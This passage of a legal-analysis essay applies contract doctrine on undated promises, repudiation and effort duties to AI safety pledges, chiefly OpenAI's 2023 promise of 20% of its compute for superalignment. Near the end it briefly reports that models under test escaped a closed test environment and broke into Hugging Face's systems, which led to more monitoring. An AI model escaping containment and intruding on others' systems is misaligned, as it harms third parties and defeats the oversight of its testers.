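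Belgian law probably influenced the judge's decision to treat AstraZeneca's promise as a duty of effort. Schanze reports that American commentators sometimes understand "best efforts" as an attitude of honesty and fairness that goes beyond ordinary good faith. The clause would not have relaxed AstraZeneca's duty to deliver under that reading, so another legal system might have treated the company more harshly.

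The finding about Oxford depends less on Belgian law, because the court applied a definition the parties had written themselves. JD Supra's commentary describes that definition as what one would expect of a commercial operator generally. Judges elsewhere had already reasoned similarly. Falstaff lost in New York partly because it turned away a distributor that would have cost it nothing, and Blackpool Airport lost in England over opening hours it controlled. Those decisions came after full trials and survived appeals, so they are better authority than the Brussels order for the rule about unused means. The order adds an example in which the product was new and the difficulties were real.

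The Belgian judge could order deliveries and set a financial penalty for each missing dose. That remedy is harder to transfer to American and English courts, which normally award damages for a broken contract.

The facts of the case limit its application to AI safety pledges more than the governing law does. The contract identified the Oxford plant, which was known to be producing vaccine, so the Commission did not have to prove that the means existed. Few safety pledges name the researchers or computers the developer will use, so a critic first has to show that the developer had suitable staff or equipment, and then that it chose to use them for something else.

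## Hick v. Raymond, Astea v. Time and Haines v. New York: what counts as a reasonable time

AstraZeneca's contract contained a delivery schedule, so nobody could dispute that the doses were late. A critic of an undated pledge must first show that the developer is late. English judges worked out how to measure the reasonable time the law allows for an undated promise in Hick v. Raymond, a dispute over a shipload of grain, and Astea v. Time, a dispute over an overdue software project. Haines v. New York, a case about a sewage plant, addresses the related problem of how long a promise lasts when it has no end date.

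### A dock strike and the circumstances that actually arose

In *Hick v. Raymond*, a ship carried grain to London under bills of lading, which record the terms of carriage. The bills set no deadline for the consignees, the firm receiving the grain, to unload it. A dockers' strike delayed the unloading, as isurv's *Hick v Raymond & Reid* recounts, and the shipowner sued.

The shipowner argued that the consignees had to supply the labour, so they should have only as long as unloading would take under ordinary circumstances. The consignees replied that they should have a reasonable time under the actual circumstances, provided they had not caused the delay themselves. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the consignees.

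In *Hick v Raymond and Reid* (Herschell and Watson, 1893), Lord Herschell wrote that there is "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract". He doubted that anyone could say what ordinary circumstances were, since conditions differ between ports and seasons, and bad weather can last so long that it becomes extraordinary. A rule that excluded extraordinary delays would lead to constant disputes about which ones to exclude. He therefore counted all the actual circumstances, except delay that the consignees had "caused or contributed to". Lord Watson added that the same rule applied to contracts of every kind. A party can take a very long time and still keep its promise if the causes of the delay are beyond its control and it "has neither acted negligently nor unreasonably".

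This rule allows a developer extra time if, for example, its only qualified outside tester closes for six months, but not if the developer moves its own safety researchers to a product launch, even in response to a competitor's new model.

*Hick* was a simple case because a single outside event stopped all work while it lasted. Most late projects have several causes, and the party that made the promise is usually responsible for some of them.

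### A software project with many causes of delay

Time Group, a British maker and retailer of personal computers, needed software to manage repairs through its call centre. In July 2000 it hired Astea to supply the software and connect it to two other new systems, for accounting and sales. The contract set 1 August as the go-live date, although the companies had already agreed on 1 September. Out-Law's *Astea (UK) Limited v Timegroup Limited* reports that the date slipped to 30 October and then to 6 November. Astea installed the connecting software in mid-November, and Time took over the testing.

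On 6 March 2001 the managing directors met to discuss Astea's unpaid invoices. Time suggested suspending the work while it decided whether to continue, and later refused to pay. When Astea sued for payment, Time answered that Astea had abandoned the contract by failing to finish by 6 March.

At the trial, both sides accepted that Astea had owed performance within a reasonable time. The judge, Richard Seymour, described the test as "a broad consideration, with the benefit of hindsight", of everything known by the date on which the customer says time ran out. In Seymour's judgment in *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd* (2003), he listed matters that a court would probably consider:

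- any estimate the performing party gave of how long the work would take;
- whether it exceeded that estimate, and in what circumstances;
- whether the other party had to collaborate, or at least be ready to receive the work;
- whether third parties had to cooperate;
- what exactly caused the delay.

He added that the list was not complete. Much of the delay came from Time's side. Both of the other systems had serious problems, and Time was in a dispute with the supplier of one of them. Time had also been slow to choose hardware, provide information about its data and pay invoices. Astea had lost some time to staff illness, but its people had been willing and helpful during testing. In any case, Time had not been ready for the connecting software before 30 October. Seymour held that Astea had not exceeded a reasonable time by 6 March, six months after the date the companies had agreed on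 in the summer.

An estimate is therefore evidence of a reasonable time, but not a deadline. It is often the best evidence outsiders have about a pledge, because the developer knew its own staff and plans when it made the estimate. A developer that announces a safety framework "in the coming months" has given a rough estimate. If a year passes, the developer should explain the overrun under the next items on Seymour's list. Developers will rarely have the excuse that helped Astea most, since the public does not have to supply hardware or test anything before a developer can publish a report. Delay by third parties is a more plausible excuse when the pledge depends on a government laboratory or an outside auditor.

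Time had the burden of proving that Astea was late, as the shipowner had in *Hick*. Neither court shifted the burden as Friendly did in *Bloor*. Time called no expert witness. It compared Astea's original estimate with the staff assigned to the work, and argued that Astea had never committed enough people to meet its own schedule. Seymour rejected the argument. Out-Law suggests that an expert could have testified about how long the technical work should have taken, or how many people the industry would expect a supplier to assign. Researchers at other laboratories could give similar evidence about a safety pledge without seeing the developer's internal records.

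A dated promise can become undated. Mondaq's *time at large and termination of contracts for delay* explains that if the parties change the work and their contract has no way to adjust the deadline, a reasonable time replaces it. In *Shawton Engineering v DGP International Ltd*, a 2005 dispute reported by isurv about drawings for a nuclear-waste plant at Sellafield, the Court of Appeal judged what was reasonable by the circumstances when the question arose. An AI developer that expanded a dated pledge on its own initiative would have a weaker case for extra time, because it would have caused the delay itself.

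### The New York factors

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, listed its own factors for judging a reasonable time in *Zev v. Merman* (1988): the nature and object of the contract, the parties' earlier conduct, their good faith, their experience, the possible hardship to either side, and the number of days the parties specified, if any.

The New York Court of Appeals relied on *Zev* in *Savasta v. 470 Newport Assocs* (1993), where a party had waited too long to exercise a right. The sellers of two apartment buildings had become limited partners in the firm that bought them, with a 20% share of its profits. If the firm disposed of the buildings before 31 January 1985, any partner could end the partnership by written notice, but the agreement set no deadline for giving that notice.

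In November 1982 the firm transferred the buildings to a corporation and converted them into cooperative apartments. The sellers accepted $45,073.32 as their share of the profits in March 1983, then took monthly payments for 18 months without objecting. They gave notice in September 1984, about 22 months after the transfer. The court held that this was too late, even if the transfer had given them the right to end the partnership.

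Previous conduct can therefore count against the party who is waiting. If a business customer has a contractual right to safety reports and accepts several late ones without complaint, it will find it harder to argue that the next one is overdue after the same interval. An experienced developer also has less excuse for delay than a company releasing its first model, because it should know how long a safety report takes to prepare.

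The list does not rank the factors, so two judges could reach different dates on the same facts. What counts as a reasonable time is usually a question of fact for trial, but the New York case *Hegeman v Bedford* confirms that a judge can decide it without a trial when the facts are undisputed.

### How long a promise lasts when it has no end date

Some pledges describe a continuing practice, such as publishing a safety report with every new model. The developer may begin on time and later want to stop. *Haines v. New York* concerned a promise of this kind that was already more than 50 years old.

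In the early 1920s, untreated sewage from the village of Tannersville and part of the town of Hunter ran into Gooseberry Creek, which fed one of New York City's reservoirs. In a 1924 agreement with no end date, the city promised to build a sewage system there, pay all the costs of running it, and extend the sewer lines when the communities' growth required it. The village and town obtained the necessary land rights. The plant opened in 1928, and the city spent $193,000 repairing and expanding it in 1958.

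In *Haines v. City of New York*, a landowner named Haines asked to connect 50 planned houses to the sewers, and the city refused. Haines argued that the city's duty was perpetual, while the city argued that it could end the agreement whenever it liked. Gabrielli (1977), writing for New York's highest court, rejected both positions. If the parties never wrote that a continuing duty lasts forever, a court will not assume that it does. But if the circumstances and the parties' intentions point to a reasonable duration, the court supplies it, and neither side can end the agreement at will.

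The purpose of this agreement was clean water, so Gabrielli held that the city had to maintain the plant until the city no longer needed or wanted the water the plant protected. The city objected that state law now banned discharging raw sewage into such streams anyway. Gabrielli replied that the parties had not foreseen such laws in 1924, and that the city could not use them to escape a duty it had accepted. By the same reasoning, a developer could not drop a promise to test its models for a particular danger merely because a later law required somebody to control that danger. It would have a better argument if it had withdrawn the models and no longer offered anything that posed the danger.

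Gabrielli excluded several kinds of contract from this rule, including employment contracts and exclusive distribution agreements. In English law, a party can often end a continuing commercial arrangement by giving reasonable notice. Hodge (2026) reviewed the law on how long that notice must be in *Anheuser-Busch International Inc and another (Respondents) v Commonwealth Brewery Ltd*, writing for the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from the Bahamas and some other countries.

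A Bahamian company had distributed Budweiser and other beers under an unwritten agreement since 1975. In 2015 the brewer ended it with about three and a half months' notice. The distributor's lawyers asked for three and a half years. The trial judge thought 15 months would have been reasonable, but the Bahamian Court of Appeal said three to six months and accepted the notice the brewer had given.

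Hodge concluded from decisions in several countries that notice is meant to end the relationship in an orderly way and let the other side make substantial progress towards alternatives. It does not have to protect that side from every loss. The length of notice depends on the circumstances when the party gives it, and a central question is how much of the recipient's business depends on the arrangement. The Budweiser brewer's products made up less than 10% of the distributor's turnover. The 40-year relationship mattered only to the extent that it made the loss harder to adjust to.

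These rules suit different pledges. A developer that gives outside researchers free access to its models could reasonably end the programme if it gave them enough notice to finish their current studies. A promise to keep a safeguard in place while a dangerous model remains on sale is closer to *Haines*, because notice would not remove the danger the safeguard was meant to control.

### Why the city did not have to build a bigger plant

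The plant's average flow had grown from 118,000 to more than 600,000 gallons a day, well above what it was designed to treat. Everyone agreed that it could not take much more without harming the city's own water supply. The trial judge had nevertheless held that the city must provide enough capacity for new buildings. According to the partial dissent quoted in Cetient's *Haines v. City of New York*, the judge admitted that the agreement did not expressly require a larger plant, but thought it unreasonable to make the city extend the sewer lines without also making it treat the sewage they carried.

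In *Haines v. City of New York*, a majority of the intermediate appeals court agreed, in a decision by Main (1976). Gabrielli reversed the part about new connections. The city had promised a specifically described plant and future extensions of its lines, but not service to every new property, and it could refuse connections that would significantly increase the load. It therefore had to keep running the existing plant, but Haines could not connect the 50 houses.

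The trial judge had a point, since a promise to extend sewers as a town grows is worth little once the plant is full. Gabrielli's concern about overloading explains why the city could refuse to connect the houses, but not why it did not have to pay for more capacity. On that question he relied on the agreement, which described one plant and provided for growth only in the lines. By contrast, the contract in Cetient's *Village of Mount Kisco v. City of New York* mentioned "making proper allowance for increase in population".

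AI models have grown in number and size much faster than Tannersville grew. Suppose a developer pledges to maintain a 20-person team that tests its models for cybersecurity risks, and then begins releasing four times as many models. Under *Haines*, it must keep the team but need not enlarge it, even if each model now gets a quarter as much of the team's time. If it had pledged to test every new model to a stated standard, it would have to pay for whatever staff the extra models required. Critics sometimes read a pledge to maintain a team as a pledge to test every model to a stated standard.

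### Fixing a date by notice

A party who is tired of waiting can replace the vague "reasonable time" limit with a specific date. Time is "of the essence" when missing a deadline allows the other side to end the contract. If it is not, lateness may still be a breach and lead to damages, but the contract usually continues.

New York Appellate Digest (2024) reports a case in which a property sale had been postponed indefinitely and the buyer failed to attend a closing. The court refused to order the sale without a trial. When a closing has no date, one party has to set one before it can claim the other is in default. Its notice must state clearly that time is of the essence, give the other side a reasonable time to act, and warn that missing the date will count as default.

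Judges enforce these conditions. In *Rodrigues NBA, LLC v Allied XV, LLC* (2018), a New York trial court treated a seller's notice as ineffective because it gave the buyer too little time. In *B&M Zhou, LLC v CA Plaza, LLC*, the buyer waited two years and then gave 23 days' notice of a closing. A New York appeals court upheld a refusal to rule for the buyer without a trial.

English law is similar. SCL's *Time For Performance in IT Contracts* cites *Rickards v. Oppenheim* (1950), in which the buyer of a Rolls-Royce chassis ordered a body for it by a fixed date. When the builder missed that date, the buyer kept pressing for delivery instead of cancelling, then gave notice of a final date. According to *Behzadi v Shaftsbury Hotels* (1992), a party can serve such a notice as soon as the original date has passed. For an undated promise, the nearest equivalent is the end of the reasonable time,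 so a cautious party would wait until then to serve notice.

Time Group never sent Astea a notice, which Out-Law considers one of the main weaknesses in Time's defence. A campaign group can send a developer a similar notice, asking it to carry out a pledge by a stated date and explaining why that date is feasible. The letter would have no legal effect unless the group had a contract with the developer, but if the developer refused to name any date, that would be useful evidence of how seriously it takes the pledge.

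### Demanding an assurance

Under American law, a party with reasonable grounds to expect a serious breach may demand adequate assurance of performance before the time for performance has run out (American Law Institute, *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 251*, "When a Failure to Give Assurance May Be Treated as a Repudiation"). Where reasonable, it may also suspend its own performance until it receives that assurance. If no adequate assurance arrives within a reasonable time, it may treat the failure as a refusal to perform.

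New Jersey courts ask juries to check, in order, whether the plaintiff had reasonable grounds to expect a breach, whether the plaintiff demanded an assurance, and whether the defendant failed to give an adequate one in time. The Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule for sales of goods and allows no more than 30 days for the answer. Many American states have extended the idea to other contracts, but English law has no equivalent.

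A developer might give reasonable grounds for such a demand by dissolving the team responsible for a promised safety project. What counts as adequate assurance depends on the case. A new team leader, a budget and a schedule would address the concern directly, while a statement that safety remains a core value would not. The rule is useful because it makes the party with the information disclose some of it, but only a party to the contract can invoke the rule.

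### What amounts to repudiation

A party repudiates a contract by showing, in words or conduct, that it will not perform. The other party can then sue without waiting for the reasonable time to end.

Courts have traditionally required a clear refusal before finding that a party repudiated a contract. Williston's *Positiveness Of Repudiation* illustrates this with *Dingley v. Oler*, an 1886 US Supreme Court decision. A firm had taken a cargo of ice and agreed to return the same amount during the following season, which ended in September 1880. In July it wrote that it must "decline to ship the ice for you this season", and offered either cash at 50 cents a ton or ice once the market price fell to that level. The court held that this was not a final refusal, since the firm might still deliver ice. The ruling was generous to the firm, which had declined to deliver in the season when delivery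 was due.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code's official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes, asking for more than the contract provides is not by itself a repudiation. It becomes one if a fair reader would take it as a refusal to perform unless the other side accepts conditions that go beyond the contract. For example, a developer that promised without conditions to publish its safety tests would come close to repudiation if it announced that it would do so only if its competitors published theirs, but not if it announced that it was "reviewing its approach" to publication.

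A party can repudiate a contract through its conduct. Out-Law's *Court finds repudiation in software customer's non-co-operation* reports an English case in which a customer did so by failing to cooperate with its supplier. But slow work rarely amounts to repudiation. In *Astea*, Seymour considered whether the company would have repudiated the contract if it had been late. According to CMS's *Clarification on what constitutes 'Reasonable time' for performance*, his test was whether the extra wait would deprive the customer, in commercial terms, of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. Astea had never refused to finish and was still assigning adequate staff, so it would not have repudiated the contract even if it had been late.

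This test leaves more room for a complaint about AI safety work than for one about call-centre software. If the software arrives a year late, it is still useful for years, but safety work on one generation of models soon loses its value. A developer that keeps working, but slowly, could therefore deprive the other party of nearly everything it was promised.

### When the period for suing begins

A party who waits too long to sue loses the right to do so. New York generally allows six years for contract claims and California allows four for written contracts, normally counted from the breach. An undated promise is broken only when the reasonable time ends, so a court must decide when that happened before it can apply the limit. Later courts cite the New York Appellate Division's decision in *Lituchy v. Guinan Lithographic Co* (1977) on claims that expired this way.

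This can reverse the arguments the two sides would normally make. Suppose a developer made a binding promise in New York in January 2018, never carried it out, and was sued in December 2026. If a reasonable time was two years, the breach occurred in January 2020 and the claim expired in January 2026. If it was four years, the breach occurred in January 2022 and the claim has not expired. The developer would therefore argue that it should have acted quickly, while the plaintiff would argue that the work could reasonably have taken much longer. Time limits also played a part in *Musk v. Altman*.

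California's demand rule, from *Leonard v. Rose*, can postpone both the breach and the start of the four-year limitations period until the developer refuses a demand for performance.

### One undated promise on a calendar

Suppose a charity pays an AI developer $2 million, and in return the developer promises in writing to commission an independent security audit and publish the results. They sign on 1 March 2025 and set no deadline, but the developer estimates that the work will take 12 months. The only suitable auditor then becomes unavailable for three months through nobody's fault. The developer delays the audit by another four months by moving its security engineers to a product launch.

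The rows below are alternative versions of what happens next, in order of date.

| Route | What happens | First day the charity can treat the promise as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Repudiation | The chief executive writes to the charity on 20 November 2025 that there will be no audit | 20 November 2025 |
| Demand for assurance | The developer dissolves its security team, and the charity's demand of 10 January 2026 gets no answer within 30 days | 10 February 2026 |
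| Reasonable time | The 12-month estimate and the three excused months end on 1 June 2026 with no audit | 2 June 2026 |
| Demand and refusal in California | The charity first asks for the audit on 1 July 2026, and the developer refuses a week later | 8 July 2026 |
| Date fixed by notice | On 15 June 2026 the charity makes time of the essence and sets a deadline of 30 September | 1 October 2026 |

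The 30 days in the second row come from the rule for goods, and a court could allow more or less time for a service. In the last row, the developer is already late on 2 June and may owe damages from then. Missing the September deadline also lets the charity end the contract. If New York law applied, the charity would have until June 2032 to sue over the June breach.

The June date is also the easiest to dispute, because it leaves out the four months the engineers spent on the product launch. If the developer persuaded a court to count them, the reasonable time would run until 1 October 2026. The charity's September deadline would then be a day too early, and its notice might have no effect.

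## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made its best-known safety pledge, promising a fifth of the computing power it then had, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge set no interim deadlines. Within a year, people familiar with the work told a reporter that the team responsible had received only a small part of that computing power. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has seven months left to fulfill the pledge.

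### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They were starting a team called Superalignment to find out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI would give this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which in practice means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

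The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding any it acquired later. Some readers missed this limit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, for example, described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

It is less clear who was to receive the compute. Sutskever and Leike called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", so the compute was not necessarily for that team alone. They also wrote that the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and other risks, so the compute was for one problem rather than for safety work in general.

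OpenAI hoped to solve the problem within four years but warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It therefore owes only effort on the research, but it must supply the compute it pledged. If it has supplied too little when the four years end, it has failed to perform, however hard it tried. Before then, outsiders can judge only how it is going about the task.

### What the team received

By late May 2024, Sutskever and Leike had resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI had closed the team and told the remaining 25 or so members that it was moving them to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

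The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviews every quarter. Between reviews, researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

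One source added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but the source said the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

A figure for the team's share of OpenAI's computing power emerged in 2026. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the two reporters' New Yorker investigation of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a summary of the investigation in the technology newsletter Tech Brew, the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. It is unclear whether that is a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later.

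The two reports agree, but they may share some sources. Researchers also have an interest in a bigger budget, and most AI teams want more chips than they get. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or company shares. After resigning, however, Leike posted under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

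Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. Both accounts describe a shortage, so the difference matters mainly for judging OpenAI's motive.

### How OpenAI has described the pledge since

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and describing their approach to safety. Kahn takes their reply to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing models already in development than on theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe.

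In July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage of its computing power it was giving to safety research (US Senate, 2024).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

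Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but his version replaces superintelligence alignment with safety in general and omits the four-year limit.

### What 20% requires at each date

OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for the compute it had secured, so this example uses invented units. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, it owes 20 by July 2027. The table shows how much it should have supplied by the time of Kahn's report and by early December 2026, under three possible schedules.

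| Schedule | After 10 months (May 2024) | After 41 months (December 2026) | After 48 months (July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 5 units a year | 4.2 | 17.1 | 20 |
| Late: 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 20 |
| Everything on the last day | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On a stricter reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of the July 2023 chips' output in each of the four years. If those chips can supply 100 units a year, OpenAI would owe 80 units in total. The example uses 20, which favours OpenAI.

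Suppose also that OpenAI used 100 units during the first year, and that the team received 1% to 2% of them. Over ten months, that is 0.8 to 1.7 units. The team would then have received between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was due on the even schedule, but all of what it was due on the late schedule, and perhaps twice as much. The New Yorker's figure alone therefore does not prove that OpenAI was behind.

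The promise becomes easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grows. The company has greatly expanded its plans for data centres and chips, and a letter to it from Senator Warren puts its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. The growth of its compute since 2023 can't be worked out from that sum, so the next table simply assumes that the total doubles every year.

| Year ending | OpenAI's total compute use (units) | Share needed to supply all 20 units that year |
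|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100 | 20% |
| July 2025 | 200 | 10% |
| July 2026 | 400 | 5% |
| July 2027 | 800 | 2.5% |

If OpenAI had supplied only 2 units by December 2026, it would still owe 18. It would use about 467 units in the remaining seven months, so it could keep the pledge by giving the problem just under 4% of its compute until July. If its compute had not grown, it would need to give 31%.

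OpenAI can still keep its promise, so nobody can say that delay has made performance impossible. But OpenAI can hardly argue that keeping the promise would be too burdensome, because its computing power has grown so much that the promised amount is now a small share of the total.

### A clear object

OpenAI's pledge easily meets Longmore's requirement in *Jet2* for a clear object. It gives a percentage, the stock of compute the percentage applies to, and a defined research problem, which makes it more specific than most safety pledges.

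The unit for measuring the 20% is still unsettled. OpenAI could count chips, hours of chip time or calculations performed, and an old chip performs fewer calculations per hour than a new one. OpenAI promised only a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, and those chips were ageing by 2024, which weakens the complaint about old hardware. But if the team got the worst of those chips, UNIDROIT's rule that quality must be reasonable and no worse than average would count against OpenAI.

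Some research also serves two purposes, since a method for detecting deception in a current model may help with much more capable ones. A judge would have trouble deciding a dispute over a few such projects, but not one over a shortfall as large as Kahn's sources describe.

### OpenAI's other priorities as a yardstick

Unlike Johnson & Johnson, OpenAI did not promise the same effort it gave its own priority projects. But it called the problem "critical to achieve our mission", and its chief scientist made the work his main research focus. So it is fair to ask whether OpenAI treated the team as it treated other research it considered critical.

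The refused requests suggest that it did not. Leike went further and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a good position to know, but he gave no figures.

In *Fortis*, Will could use Velys as a comparison, but Kahn does not report how often OpenAI's managers refused flex requests from the teams building products. If chips were so scarce in early 2024 that most teams were refused, the refusals of the Superalignment team's requests are much weaker evidence against OpenAI than if OpenAI refused that team unusually often.

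However, equal treatment would not be a complete defence for OpenAI, just as it was not for Falstaff, because OpenAI promised a particular amount of compute. A shortage that affected every team might justify supplying that amount later, but not supplying less.

### Signs of indifference

Under the rule in *Bloor*, evidence of indifference would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. The best such evidence is the statement by Kahn's source that nobody set a schedule or a method of counting. OpenAI could have set either in an afternoon without using any chips. Falstaff's failure to set sales goals counted against it for the same reason.

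Managers also refused the team's requests for compute when it had received far less than the promised share, and OpenAI closed the team ten months into a four-year programme. A company may have good reasons to reorganise its research, but one that cared about the pledge would probably have told the team's members how the promised compute would be used on the problem after they moved.

Some evidence favors OpenAI. It put its chief scientist in charge of the work, moved most of its earlier alignment team into it, and publicly repeated the pledge in 2024. Leike seems to have been impressed at first. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his remark that "20% of compute is not a small amount". This makes it unlikely that OpenAI never meant the promise. It is weaker evidence that the company still cared by early 2024, because a company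 can try hard at first and then stop, as Falstaff did after three years.

If Kahn's sources are right, the evidence is probably enough to shift the burden, though it is weaker than the sworn testimony and company records in *Bloor*. A court would want to hear McGrew and Murati explain the refusals before it decided.

OpenAI would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. That would be difficult because the pledge covered only compute it already had, much as AstraZeneca already had the Oxford plant. OpenAI could point to its finances, since Warren's letter cites a projection that it would burn more than $140 billion from 2024 to 2029. But Friendly excused a company from further effort only if it faced financial disaster, and OpenAI was taking on far larger commitments at the same time.

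OpenAI could answer more easily by publishing the percentage of its July 2023 compute that it has used on superintelligence alignment, without revealing the total. Kwon's assurance that the company was upholding the pledge did not include that percentage.

### Why the pledge is not yet overdue

OpenAI set an end date for the full amount, so a court would have no reason to apply the reasonable-time rule from *Hick* and *Astea*. Until 5 July 2027, a critic cannot establish nonperformance just by showing that OpenAI has supplied fewer than the 20 units. The critic would need to show that OpenAI has either repudiated the pledge or failed to make the effort the pledge required before that date.

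OpenAI's simplest defence is that it always planned to supply most of the compute late. The research plan gives this some support. Sutskever and Leike wanted to first build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, and then "use vast amounts of compute" to expand its work. Under that plan, the team would need less compute while developing its methods than when running thousands of automated researchers.

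The defence fails if OpenAI uses it to justify delivering all the compute on the last day. The company announced the compute as a means of solving the problem within four years, and compute that arrives on the last day cannot help with that. It also wrote that it was dedicating the compute "over" the four years, which suggests a continuing supply. Cardozo's method in *Wood* leads to the same answer, since a promise that allowed OpenAI to do nothing for 47 months would have been of very little use to anyone who relied on it.

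A moderately late schedule is therefore reasonable, but only if the company actually planned it. If OpenAI had planned to supply 1 unit a year and then 17, it could produce the plan, and the research leaders would presumably have known about it. According to Kahn's source, they were never told. A schedule that a company invents after a complaint deserves as little weight as Johnson & Johnson's late claims about technical flaws.

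Delay also has a downside that the units do not measure. OpenAI warned in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, recalls that results in mid-2023, around the time of the pledge, persuaded him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. A company that believed this had reason to start the research early.

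The case for repudiation is weak. Closing a team might show a refusal to perform, but OpenAI moved the members to other jobs and then told the senators that the pledge still stood. Tech Brew reports that when The New Yorker asked to meet OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." This offhand answer from one representative is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is not a clear refusal by the company. Pachocki's essay, published in September 2026, discusses how to keep increasingly capable AI aligned and calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI probably would not have published it if the company had given up on the problem.

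The best argument for repudiation is that OpenAI changed the pledge's purpose. If Altman meant that spending on any kind of safety would satisfy the pledge, he was offering something other than what OpenAI had promised. The ice company in *Dingley* did the same when it offered cash, but the Supreme Court did not treat its letter as a final refusal. OpenAI's position is less clear than the ice company's, because spending on "safety efforts across the entire company" could still include 20% for superintelligence alignment.

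A failure of effort is easier to argue because it depends mainly on the missing schedule and the refused requests, and does not require proof that OpenAI will miss the 2027 date. But it would cover only OpenAI's conduct up to May 2024. There is much less evidence about how much compute OpenAI has given the problem since then.

### The defence that the pledge covered the whole company

OpenAI's strongest answer to Kahn is that his sources knew how much computing power the Superalignment team received, but OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". If other teams used 15 units on superintelligence alignment, the company could be close to keeping its promise even though the Superalignment team got almost nothing.

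The wording partly supports this reading. The same sentence in the announcement described contributions ranging from new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", so engineers outside the team could do some of the promised work. But the opening lines introduced the team and the compute together, as parts of one effort, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter treated the compute as the team's. In *Patel*, the California court held the sellers to what their words and the circumstances conveyed, and most readers in 2023 would have expected the team to get a large share of the compute.

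The pledge's wording does not support Altman's broader version, because OpenAI expressly distinguished the new research from its existing work on current models and on misuse. If a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice counted towards the 20%, that distinction would disappear. Counting it would resemble Johnson & Johnson's attempt to count the Verb robot, and even some of its legal fees, as spending on Auris.

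Other teams may also have had fewer people to do the work. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. The departures do not prove that OpenAI supplied less compute, since fewer researchers can still use a great deal of it, but they make it harder to assume that other teams took over the work. Only OpenAI knows which teams received compute, so it is fair to expect the company to name them.

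### The defence that research priorities changed

OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". It could argue that testing models in development, as Altman and Brockman proposed, proved more useful than the team's work.

In that sentence, which ended the description of its research plan, OpenAI also predicted "entirely new research areas" as it learned more about the problem. A fair reader would take this to mean that OpenAI could change its methods, for example by dropping the automated researcher, but would still have to use the compute for superintelligence alignment. The Delaware Supreme Court similarly read Johnson & Johnson's discretion as a choice among reasonable ways to reach the agreed goal.

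Testing a new model can be one of those paths if researchers learn from it how to control more capable systems, but not if its only purpose is to decide whether a product is ready to sell. Most testing probably falls in between, and there OpenAI deserves some latitude, as Leggatt suggested judges should give business decisions.

### The defence that OpenAI now spends more on safety

In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of 20%. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had begun monitoring its riskiest work more closely, which added about 20% to the compute used for that work. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did so after models under test had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company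 that hosts AI software, and after an unreleased model had shown strong hacking abilities.

The two percentages match by coincidence. The pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for certain work three years later. But the amounts could be comparable. In the example, OpenAI uses 800 units in the fourth year. If the monitoring covered work that used 100 of those units, it would add 20 units, as much as OpenAI promised for the whole four years.

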